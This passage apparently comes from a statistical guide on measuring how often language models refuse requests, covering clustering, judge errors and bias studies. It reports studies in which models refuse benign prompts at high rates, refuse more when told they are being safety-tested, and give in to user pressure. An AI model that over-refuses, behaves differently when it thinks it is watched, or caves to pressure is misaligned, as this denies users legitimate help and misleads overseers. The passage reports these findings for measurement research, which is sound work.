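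All the models had their highest refusal rates for Jews and Muslims among the religions and their lowest for Taoists. Khorramrouz and Levy ran a chi-square test for each combination of model and attribute (gender, religion, nationality and sexual orientation), and 15 of the 16 were significant at the 5% level. The exception was GPT-4o on gender. (The text gives p = 0.087 for it, while the appendix gives 0.209, which is the value that follows from the reported χ² of 10.87 with 8 degrees of freedom.)

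These tests don't account for the matching between prompts. For gender, chi-square treats the 4,000 prompts as unrelated, although they are 800 templates with five names each. This usually makes the p-values too large, because some templates are far more likely to trigger a refusal than others, and chi-square counts that variation as noise. The 15 significant results would therefore probably remain significant in a matched test.

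The result for GPT-4o and gender is less secure. From counts in Khorramrouz and Levy's analysis of refusal length, we can work out that GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 templates for all five genders, so only the other 156 could show a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that it refused 76 of those for no gender and 80 for exactly three, and that refusals across all 800 templates totalled 678, 685, 692, 699 and 706 for the five genders. Chi-square on refusals against all other replies would then give 5.2 (p = 0.26), while Cochran's Q would give 20.4 (p = 0.0004). The real split may give a smaller Q, but the published result is weak evidence that GPT-4o treats the genders alike.

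Khorramrouz and Levy did use a matched test, Friedman's test, for the length of refusals. It ranks the versions within each template and compares the ranks, so it suits lengths and other graded outcomes. Cochran's Q requires a yes-or-no outcome, so an evaluator would first have to decide whether partial refusals count as refusals.

If the prompts differ only in the names, a significant matched test shows that changing the name changes the refusal rate. It is harder to settle whether this is bias. Khorramrouz and Levy argue that a model should judge a request by its content and intent, regardless of the group named. One could reply that the same words can carry different risks for different groups. A piece urging employers to reject Canadians is unlikely to have much effect in most places, but the same piece about transgender women could add to existing discrimination. Khorramrouz and Levy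 did not measure how severe the harm would be for each group, so we can't tell from their data how much of the gap a difference in risk would justify.

### When prompts are matched but models or personas are the sample

Matching prompts does not help if the claim is about something other than prompts. Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain differences between models. But the claim that American models refuse more than Asian ones is about models, and the main comparison had only ten American and six Asian ones. They therefore reduced each model to its refusal rate on benign prompts and compared the two groups with a one-sided Mann-Whitney test. The American model had the higher rate in the equivalent of 33 of the 60 possible pairings (p = 0.393). Recounting from the rates in the paper gives 38 of 60 (p ≈ 0.21), which is still far from significant.

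Using replies as the unit would have given a very different answer. The American models refused 24.4% of the time on average and the Asian models 16.8%. With 235 replies per model, an ordinary z-test gives p = 4 × 10⁻⁸. But one Asian model, Kimi K2.6, refused 91.5% of the time while the other five refused at most 6%, so adding or dropping a single model could reverse the gap. Testing more prompts can't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of models. The ten American models may not even count as ten independent observations, since four come from Anthropic.

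The choice of unit also affects the comparison between companies. Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. The 95% interval runs from 15 to 30 when the analysis groups replies by prompt, and from 6 to 78 when it groups them by model.

Studies in which users state their identity face the same problem with personas. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write five short self-introductions for each identity in a single message. They then placed each introduction before the same set of sensitive requests. They compared identities with a two-way *analysis of variance* (ANOVA), which divides the variation in refusals into parts due to identity, request and the combination of the two, and tests whether each part is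 larger than chance would produce. On requests for dangerous or illegal information, GPT-3.5 refused the female personas significantly more often than the male ones (p = 0.02).

However, Li and colleagues also compared two sets of Black personas with each other, and two sets of White personas with each other. Sets for the same identity could differ significantly on the same type of request. A significant gap between five women and five men could therefore come from the particular biographies, which also mention jobs, hobbies and home towns. The sets did not differ significantly on requests with a political slant, but two pairs of sets are too few to show that biographies don't matter for those requests.

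The ANOVA had no term for the individual persona. If the wording of one biography makes refusals more likely on all 45 requests for dangerous or illegal information, the analysis counts this as 45 pieces of evidence instead of one. For a claim about women in general, the sample is five biographies, and these are not independent because the model wrote them together. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the persona sets they used.

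A second measure shows how much this matters. It scores how closely a persona's pattern of refusals resembles that of conservative personas rather than liberal ones. The five Asian-American personas average −0.17 and the five Hispanic ones −0.20. Four of the Hispanic personas score between −0.28 and −0.21, but the Cuban-American one scores −0.05. Welch's t-test on these ten scores gives p = 0.5, so they provide no real evidence that the two identities differ. A better design would generate many personas separately for each identity, average each persona's refusals over the requests, and compare those averages between identities.

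Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, varied more of the surrounding conditions, using 15 short personas, nine phrasings of the instructions, three text-classification tasks and 16 open models. Testing all 135 combinations of persona and phrasing on every text would have been expensive, so they drew ten at random for each text. The comparison is only partly matched because two personas did not always receive the same text, but random assignment prevents one persona from systematically receiving more sensitive texts.

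Task and model affected refusal rates more than persona did. Averaged over personas, refusal rates on the task of rating offensive language ranged from 0% for one model to 87% for another. Averaged over models and tasks, they ranged only from about 4% for an able-bodied persona to 15% for a Black one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. But personas had large effects in some models. Adding one raised refusals on the offensive-language task from almost none to 13% for Gemma 2 9B and from none to 17% for Qwen 1.5 32B, while several other models hardly refused with or without one. So a gap between personas in one model on one task may be real even if it doesn't appear in another model.

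## What if prompts are repeated, paraphrased or sampled several times?

Suppose the evaluator collects five replies from each version to each of the 400 prompts, and the refusal rates stay at 17.5% and 13.5%. Each version now has 2,000 labels, but the test shouldn't treat them as independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to agree, so five of them provide less evidence than single replies to five different prompts. Paraphrases of one question cause the same problem. Outcomes that tend to agree because they share a source form a *cluster*.

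### Two kinds of noise

A different sample of prompts would have given a different refusal rate, and so might a second run on the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first kind of variation *data noise* and the second *prediction noise*. Let x be the probability that the model refuses a given prompt. With K replies to each of n prompts, Miller adds the two kinds together:

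Var(refusal rate) = [ Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K ] / n.

Var(x) measures how much prompts differ in their chance of refusal, and E(x(1 − x)) is the average variance of a single label around that chance. Sampling more replies per prompt shrinks only the second term.

The *within-prompt correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from the first term. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to refuse every prompt, and 1 if it either always refuses or never refuses each prompt. Suppose it is 0.6 for the old version. If one reply to a prompt is a refusal, another reply to that prompt has a 67% chance of also being a refusal, compared with 17.5% for a reply to a random prompt.

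The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a rate. With K replies per prompt and a within-prompt correlation ρ, it is 1 + (K − 1)ρ. Here K = 5 and ρ = 0.6, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the 2,000 replies estimate the rate about as precisely as 2,000/3.4 ≈ 590 independent replies would.

| Replies per prompt | Total replies | Design effect | Equivalent independent replies | Standard error of the rate (points) |
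|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 800 | 1.6 | 500 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 588 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 12.4 | 645 | 1.50 |
| Unlimited | | | 667 | 1.47 |

In this example, sampling unlimited replies to each prompt would remove at most 40% of the variance. In Miller's example the maximum is two-thirds, because he assumes that probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the within-prompt correlation only one-third.

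An evaluator who treats the 2,000 replies as independent gets a standard error of 0.85 points. That is too small for a claim about harmless prompts in general, where the standard error is 1.57 points, and too large for a claim about only these 400 prompts, where data noise doesn't contribute and the standard error is 0.54 points.

Treating repeated replies as independent can create a false finding. The old version refused 15% of the medical prompts and 20% of the security prompts. With one reply per prompt, the two-proportion z-test gives p = 0.19. If the evaluator collects five replies per prompt, finds the same rates and enters 1,000 independent outcomes per topic, the p-value falls to 0.003. The correct p-value is 0.11. This mistake raises the Type I error rate from 5% to about 29%.

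Extra replies help much more when two versions answer the same prompts, because pairing has already removed most of the data noise. If both versions have a within-prompt correlation of 0.6, two runs of the old version would disagree on about 46 of the 400 prompts, compared with the 44 on which the old and new versions disagreed. Nearly all of those 44 disagreements could therefore be prediction noise, although the split of 30 to 14 is still evidence of a real fall. Five replies per prompt would cut the standard error of the fall from 1.65 to 0.79 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also finds that pairing helps most when prediction noise exceeds data noise, and that it can then reveal differences several times smaller.

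### Averaging, clustering and resampling

The simplest remedy is to average the replies to each prompt and test the averages. The evaluator then has 400 numbers per version, each 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Welch's t-test on the 200 medical and 200 security averages gives the correct p-value of 0.11. To compare two versions, the evaluator subtracts one version's average from the other's for each prompt and uses the paired t-test. McNemar's test no longer applies because the averages can be fractions.

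A majority vote across replies is a poor substitute for the average refusal rate. If a model refuses each of 100 prompts 40% of the time, a majority vote over five replies will label only about 32 of the prompts as refusals. With many replies per prompt, it will label almost none of them as refusals, even though a user who sends one of these prompts has a 40% chance of being refused.

*Clustered standard errors* keep the individual outcomes but allow for agreement within clusters. With s for an outcome, s̄ for the overall mean and n for the total number of outcomes, Miller's formula is

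SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ).

The sum runs over every pair of different outcomes i and j in the same cluster c. If both outcomes lie on the same side of the mean, the product of their deviations from it is positive and the standard error grows. If outcomes in a cluster are unrelated, these products cancel on average, leaving the ordinary standard error. When every prompt has the same number of replies, the formula gives almost exactly the same standard error as the per-prompt averages. To compare two versions, the evaluator applies the formula to the differences between their scores.

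Miller measured the effect on three question-answering benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. Clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, by 1.88 on MGSM, which has each question in several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring 3.05 gives a design effect of 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

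The cluster should be the largest unit that the evaluator drew independently. If the 400 prompts were 100 questions in four wordings each, with five replies to each wording, each cluster would contain 20 replies. Clustering by wording would still treat four versions of one question as independent evidence. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the phrasing of instructions affected refusals less than model, task or persona did, although this is an average and some prompts may be much more sensitive to wording. The less wording matters, the more similar the replies to different paraphrases will be, and the less information each paraphrase will add about the refusal rate.

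Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. Weidener and colleagues estimated a within-prompt correlation of only 0.022 in their study of protein-design requests. But each prompt received 95 replies, five from each of 19 models, so the design effect for the overall refusal rate would still be about 3. The correlation is low because it covers replies from very different models. A single model's replies to the same prompt would agree much more.

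The third remedy is the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole prompts, each with all five of its replies. Resampling single replies would again treat them as independent. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that give in to pressure from users, resampled whole test items because each item appeared under five kinds of pressure. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary mean.

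All three remedies depend on the number of clusters, so 2,000 replies to ten prompts are still a small sample, for which normal approximations can fail.

### How stable are refusals?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, for a total of 70,080 replies. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label.

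Some of this instability comes from replies that are borderline between compliance and refusal. On average, 24.9% of prompts changed label under the three-way scheme. That figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that single replies matched the majority label of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. When he held the temperature fixed and compared single replies with the majority of five, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends at least three replies per prompt when pooling temperatures, and using three raised agreement to 95.1%.

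This advice suits an evaluator who wants to know how a model treats each particular prompt. When estimating a refusal rate, errors in opposite directions largely cancel, so a rate based on single replies isn't necessarily wrong by 7.5 points. For the same total number of replies, using more prompts usually gives a more precise rate than repeating the same ones. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.6, three replies to each of 400 prompts give the same precision as 545 independent replies, compared with 1,200 if each reply comes from a different prompt.

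Stability also varies by topic. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of copyright requests were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed), compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. A design effect estimated on one topic may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Why not set the temperature to zero?

Models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where they always pick the most likely next word and should in theory repeat themselves. In Larsen's study, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label across five runs at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that rounding differences in the processor made the replies vary. Inconsistent labelling by the judge also caused some of the label changes.

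With one reply per prompt, the standard error depends only on the refusal rate and the number of prompts. Setting the temperature to zero therefore can't reduce the standard error unless it changes the refusal rate, even if it makes the model perfectly repeatable.

Miller uses a model that gives one-word answers to show how setting the temperature to zero can turn prediction noise into data noise. Suppose the probability of refusal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The variance of a single label is 1/4, of which 1/12 is data noise and 1/6 is prediction noise. At temperature zero, the model always refuses prompts with a refusal probability above one half and never refuses the others. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now data noise, so sampling more replies per prompt can no longer reduce it.

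Setting the temperature to zero can also change the refusal rate. If prompts' refusal probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the rate is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. The change is harder to predict for longer replies, because the most likely first word may not lead to the most common outcome. An evaluator who wants to know how often users get refusals should test at the temperature those users will have.

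### Regression with a prompt effect

Averages become awkward when an evaluator wants to compare versions and topics at once, or when some prompts have more replies than others. A *mixed-effects logistic regression* handles both by giving each prompt its own tendency to trigger refusals. For a reply to prompt j, the model is

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × security + u_j, with u_j ~ Normal(0, σ²).

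The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). "New" is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, and "security" is 1 for security prompts and 0 for medical ones. The prompt effect u_j makes prompt j more or less likely to be refused than others on the same topic, under both versions. The software estimates how much these effects vary.

*Generalised estimating equations* (GEE) leave out u_j:

log-odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × security.

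The evaluator instead specifies how outcomes in the same cluster are correlated. The simplest choice is to assume that every pair is equally correlated. The method then computes clustered standard errors, which remain valid even if the specified correlation is wrong, as long as there are enough clusters.

In the mixed model, β₁ compares the two versions on the *same prompt*, whereas in GEE it compares them over the *whole population of prompts*. For any value of u_j, the mixed model's odds ratio between the versions equals the chance that only the old version refuses divided by the chance that only the new one does. In the running example with single replies, this gives an estimate of 30/14 = 2.14. The GEE estimate comes from the overall rates and is (70/330)/(54/346) = 1.36.

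Both numbers describe the same fall from 17.5% to 13.5%. They differ because a change in the odds barely changes the chance of refusal for prompts that a model almost always answers or almost always refuses. Doubling the odds for a prompt with a 0.1% chance of refusal raises that chance only to 0.2%. The mixed model's figure is suited to questions about a given prompt, and GEE's to questions about how often users are refused. A developer who quotes the mixed model's figure as if it were GEE's would overstate the improvement.

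The mixed model also estimates how much prompts differ, as a variance σ². On the log-odds scale, the share of variance due to prompts is σ²/(σ² + 3.29), where 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. *Talked Out of the Truth* estimates σ² at 2.745 for its test items, which gives a share of 45%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also includes a prompt effect, because its prompts recur across repeated runs and test conditions.

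Weidener and colleagues instead used ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors. They say a full mixed model is unnecessary because the correlation within prompts is only 0.022. But they report a prompt variance of 0.405 on the log-odds scale, which would give a correlation of 0.11 by the formula above. Their stronger reason is that clustered standard errors don't require any assumption about how prompt effects are distributed. The bell curve that a mixed model assumes for these effects may fit poorly if the language model never refuses most prompts and always refuses a few.

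### Refusals in six languages

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used GEE to study whether models refuse more when told they are being tested. They took 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and placed one of five notes before each. The plainest note was "You are a helpful AI assistant", and the strongest added an explicit statement that the conversation was a scored safety test. Four open models answered every combination once at temperature zero, giving 47,880 replies.

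Each original prompt, with its translations, forms one cluster of about 120 replies. The estimated correlation within clusters was 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.31 for benign ones. For an overall refusal rate, a correlation of 0.45 implies a design effect of about 55, so the 23,874 usable replies to harmful prompts provide as much information as about 440 independent replies.

The explicit test note multiplied the odds of refusal by 2.85 on harmful prompts (a rise of 13.8 percentage points) and by 1.83 on benign ones (a rise of 3.9 points). Garg and colleagues state that treating the replies as independent would make the standard errors too small. Readers can roughly check this from the published results, with standard errors on the log scale.

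| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Standard error with GEE | Standard error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: explicit test note against plain note | 2.85 (2.37 to 3.43) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Harmful: note that replies are logged for quality against plain note | 1.16 (1.09 to 1.23) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Benign: Hindi against English | 3.98 (1.83 to 8.62) | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The claim holds for the first and third comparisons but not for the second. Every prompt appears with every note, so differences between prompts largely cancel, as in a paired test, and the standard error is smaller than it would be for independent replies. But the explicit test note probably affects some prompts much more than others, and each prompt's 24 replies per note (four models in six languages) share that effect, which makes the standard error larger. In the third comparison, the models refused only about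 83 of 4,000 benign English requests, probably on a small number of prompts.

Regression can also hide differences between models if it assumes that language has the same effect in all of them. In the analysis of all four models together, the odds ratio for harmful prompts in Telugu against English is 0.90, with an interval that includes 1. The odds ratio is 3.55 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.58 for Qwen3 32B, and these opposite effects largely cancel out in the combined analysis. Garg and colleagues point this out and report each model separately.

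### What do mixed models gain?

The NIST report AI 800-3 (February 2026), by Keller and colleagues, compares mixed models with simpler methods, using simulations and the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The simplest method averages the scores on all the questions and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. A second "regression-free" method also averages the scores but uses repeated trials of each question. All the outcomes concern correct answers, not refusals.

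According to NIST's summary, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For accuracy on the fixed set of questions, the simple average gave intervals that were much too wide, because they included data noise that doesn't apply there. For accuracy on similar questions in general, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three. Repeated trials narrowed them, and mixed models narrowed them further. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

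Mixed models also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The tested language models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. They answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their performance varied more between table problems. Similarly, two topics could have the same refusal rate even if the model always refuses a few prompts in the first and occasionally refuses many in the second. The first topic would be easier for a developer to fix.

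The UK AI Security Institute's software package *HiBayES* is designed for smaller samples, and Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It fits Bayesian regressions with several levels, such as replies within prompts and prompts within topics. It also uses *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has less data.

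Suppose a model refuses 17.5% of prompts overall but 40% of those about chemistry (6 of 15). If true rates usually differ between topics by about five points, a simple form of partial pooling would estimate the chemistry rate at about 22%. If the model had instead refused 80 of 200 chemistry prompts, also 40%, the estimate would be 35%. Partial pooling guards against reading too much into a few unusual replies, but it also hides a real problem if chemistry is an exception.

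The starting assumptions therefore matter most where there is the least data. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues assume that domains typically differ by only around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 1.4 percentage points at a refusal rate of 17.5%. The example's 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions are enough to override this assumption and show a gap of 37 points, but fifteen prompts per topic might be too few to do so.

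In the same example, the usual 95% intervals are almost the same as those from their model. The usual intervals are 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, and the model gives 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%. This undermines one of their arguments against simple methods, that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than the model's intervals and could lead to overconfidence. They were comparing one standard error with a 95% interval.

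### Averages or models?

*Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a set of talk slides, accepts that Miller's formulas are correct but calls his approach "very myopic". It argues that generalised linear models, which statisticians have used for half a century, already solve nearly every version of the problem. They can handle graded outcomes and several language models at once better than simple formulas for proportions can.

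Simple methods also have advantages. Anyone can recompute a per-prompt average, and a t-test on those averages doesn't assume that prompt effects follow a bell curve. Luettgau and colleagues say that their models take moderate effort to fit and a lot of effort to check. The evaluator must confirm that the estimation has settled on a stable answer and that the starting assumptions are reasonable. Mistakes in this work are harder for readers to spot than mistakes in an average.

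Per-prompt averages are enough for the running example, which has the same number of replies to every prompt and one difference to test. A regression is more useful for data like those of Garg and colleagues, where prompts, languages, models and notes all vary together, or when some topics have very few prompts. In either case, Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Without it, readers can't tell 2,000 replies to 400 prompts from replies to 2,000 different prompts.

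## What do mistakes in labelling refusals do to the test?

The tests described so far assume that the judge's labels are correct, but judges make mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common on both versions make a real difference look smaller than it is. If the judge makes more mistakes on one version, the test can detect a difference that doesn't exist.

### Equal error rates

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its *specificity* is the share of other replies that it labels as non-refusals. If the true refusal rate is θ, the observed rate combines the refusals that the judge catches with the answers that it mistakes for refusals:

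observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

= θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity).

If both error rates are the same for two versions, the last term disappears when we subtract one observed rate from the other:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

The factor in brackets, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.85. True rates of 17.5% and 13.5% appear as 19.9% and 16.5%, so the four-point fall appears as 3.4 points.

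Equal error rates don't cause extra false findings, because equal true rates still give equal observed rates. They do reduce power, by more than the shrinkage in the observed difference suggests. If the running example's split of 30 to 14 discordant pairs is the true one, and this judge errs independently on each reply, we would expect an observed split of about 44 to 31. Most of the extra discordant pairs come from the 316 prompts that both versions answered, where the judge mistakes one answer for a refusal. McNemar's χ² falls from 5.82 to 2.46, and the p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.12.

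Specificity matters most when refusals are rare. A judge that labels one in 1,000 non-refusals as a refusal adds about 0.1 percentage points to the measured refusal rate, which is more than the 0.08% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.1.

### Errors that differ between versions

Now suppose that both versions refuse 15% of prompts and the judge never labels an answer as a refusal. It detects 98% of blunt refusals but only 40% of soft ones, which change the subject or offer general advice. If soft refusals make up 5% of the old version's refusals and 40% of the new version's, the same judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on the old version and 0.75 on the new one. The observed refusal rates are then 14.25% and 11.25%, a difference of three points even though the true rates are equal.

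Adding prompts makes this false result more statistically significant. Pairing does too if both versions refuse the same prompts, because it removes noise that would otherwise hide the judge's errors.

| Prompts | Unpaired p | Paired p, if both versions refuse the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.000003 |
| 2,000 | 0.0045 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The same errors can hide a real change. If the new version's true rate had risen to 19%, its observed rate would be 14.25%, the same as the old version's.

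### How accurate are refusal judges?

Two recent papers checked judges against human labels. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 replies from 32 models. A keyword rule with 31 stock phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. The SORRY-Bench judge, a model trained to detect refusals, missed only seven but mislabelled more non-refusals as refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used 50 replies and found a similar contrast between a phrase rule and a safety classifier, Llama-3.2-8B-Guard. The last two columns show the running example with each judge's error rates applied, again taking 17.5% and 13.5% as the true rates.

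| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Observed rates | Observed fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule (200 replies) | 56% | 96% | 0.53 | 13.0% and 10.9% | 2.1 |
| SORRY-Bench judge (200 replies) | 93% | 88% | 0.80 | 26.3% and 23.1% | 3.2 |
| Phrase rule (50 replies) | 36% | 100% | 0.36 | 6.3% and 4.9% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-8B-Guard (50 replies) | 84% | 88% | 0.72 | 24.6% and 21.7% | 2.9 |

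These error rates depend on how a model words its refusals, so they may not carry over to other prompts or models, and they can differ between the two subgroups or model versions being compared.

### When a request for the full prompt counts as a refusal

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models by asking them to complete sentence fragments, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some prompts described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man. Others omitted this description and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. A keyword rule flagged none of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies as refusals. It flagged 28.9% of Gemma 3 12B's replies when the user was described as Black and 20.7% when the user was described as White.

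Two reviewers then checked 504 replies. They agreed with all 168 flags and found two or three missed refusals among the other 336 replies, for an average sensitivity of 98.5%. That figure is too high for the full data because the audit had only two unflagged replies for each flagged one, whereas Gemma's full data had between six and seven. If all the misses were Gemma's, scaling them up to its full data gives roughly 140 to 200 missed refusals and a sensitivity of about 90% to 93%.

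The audit sampled by model, topic and label, but not by user identity, so it can't show whether the keyword rule's sensitivity differed between replies to the Black and White users. Still, missed refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rule flagged 182 more replies to the Black user than to the White user, so for misses to explain that difference, nearly all of the estimated misses across Gemma's six conditions would have to be replies to the White user.

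The definition of refusal matters more. Of Gemma's 1,743 flagged replies, 1,705 were "soft refusals", such as asking the user for the full prompt. Only 38 were explicit refusals, 7 of them to the user identified as Black and 15 to the user identified as White. Counting only explicit refusals reverses the gap, although 7 against 15 is compatible with chance (Fisher's p = 0.13).

Haq and Saldías argue that soft refusals should count because the user still doesn't get the completed sentence, and because a real need for context would not depend on the user's race. The second argument is good evidence that the race label changed Gemma's behaviour, but it doesn't show that asking for more text is a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* labels a deflection with no substance as a refusal but a request for missing text as ambiguous. Under those rules, many of the 1,705 replies would probably not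 count as refusals. It is safest to say that Gemma left more sentences incomplete when the user was identified as Black.

### A classifier that took negative sentiment for refusal

In *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, Yu, Choi and Kim (2025) generated sensitive questions from human rights news and put them to GPT-3.5 in six languages. They asked for deliberately unacceptable answers and used McNemar's test to compare refusals between each pair of languages on each of 17 topics. Refusals differed significantly in 244 of the 255 comparisons.

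Yu and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether each reply discussed the topic or refused to answer, but it sometimes misclassified negative sentiment as refusal. GPT-3.5 was complying when it wrote something hostile, so a language in which it wrote harsher answers could appear to have more refusals. Yu and colleagues added a filter based on the classifier's confidence and a list of refusal phrases in each language. They report that a pilot test supported the filter, but they had no human labels to calculate error rates by language from. In tests of six other models, some replied in English to Korean prompts, which may have caused further errors.

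With this many questions, even a small difference in error rates would produce a significant result. The children's rights topic has about 2,200 questions. Suppose GPT-3.5 refused the same half of them in two languages, and the classifier caught 95% of the refusals in one and 90% in the other. McNemar's χ² would be about 20, with p near 0.00001. Yu and colleagues found that refusal rates were consistently highest in Chinese and Hindi and lowest in German, but a consistent classifier error in one language would also produce such a pattern.

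### Does a constant bias cancel?

Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. The formula for the observed difference partly supports this. If the error rates are equal, the amount that false alarms add to both refusal rates cancels and the difference has the correct direction, but missed refusals and false alarms still shrink it. Equal error rates are hard to achieve, and using the same judge with the same instructions doesn't guarantee them.

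*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether errors cancel when a judge compares two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions with known answers, and two larger language models judged whether each answer was correct. In mathematics, Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels put it 4.6 points behind under one judge and 3.8 under the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but the labels put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

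Recognising a refusal is usually easier than grading a biology answer, so errors this large are less likely in refusal studies. But Fiedler's results show that judge errors don't reliably cancel out, and that an interval based only on the number of prompts doesn't reflect any error that remains.

### Correcting the rates

If the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, solving the first formula for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which comes from disease screening:

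corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both values from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry that uncertainty into the variance of the corrected rate:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

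Here p is the observed rate over n replies, θ is the corrected rate, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. The human-labelled sample contains m₁ true refusals and m₀ other replies. The three terms represent uncertainty from the test set, from specificity and from sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly so that a judge that makes no errors in a small sample isn't treated as certain to be perfect.

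For the false three-point drop with 2,000 prompts, the raw 95% interval is 0.9 to 5.1 points (ignoring the pairing). If people label 100 refusals and 100 other replies from each version and find sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.75, with no false alarms, both corrected rates are 15%. With the adjusted counts, the interval for the difference is about −4 to 4 points, so the false finding disappears, but the interval is twice as wide. Unlimited prompts would narrow it only to about ±3.3 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

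The evaluator needs human labels from each version. Pooling the two sets of labels gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.85 for both versions and corrected rates of 16.8% and 13.2%, which increases the false drop from 3 points to 3.5. Fiedler found a much larger effect in biology, where one shared correction increased Gemma's apparent deficit under the first judge from 12.7 to 33.0 points. He recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A shared correction can still make the comparison worse when the interval for that difference includes zero, as happened in mathematics.

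*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine human and machine labels. People label a random sample of each version's replies, and

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in the sample).

With λ = 1, this corrects the judge's overall rate by its average error in the sample. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead by 14.9 and 13.7 points. The direction was correct, but both leads were far too large.

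Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction, while Fiedler found PPI++ more reliable, largely because they consider different problems. Prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled sample has a different refusal rate from the full set, as an old sample might. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the rates to differ but assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. When people label a fresh random sample from each version, each sample's refusal rate should differ from its full set's only by chance, so PPI++ is usually the better choice.

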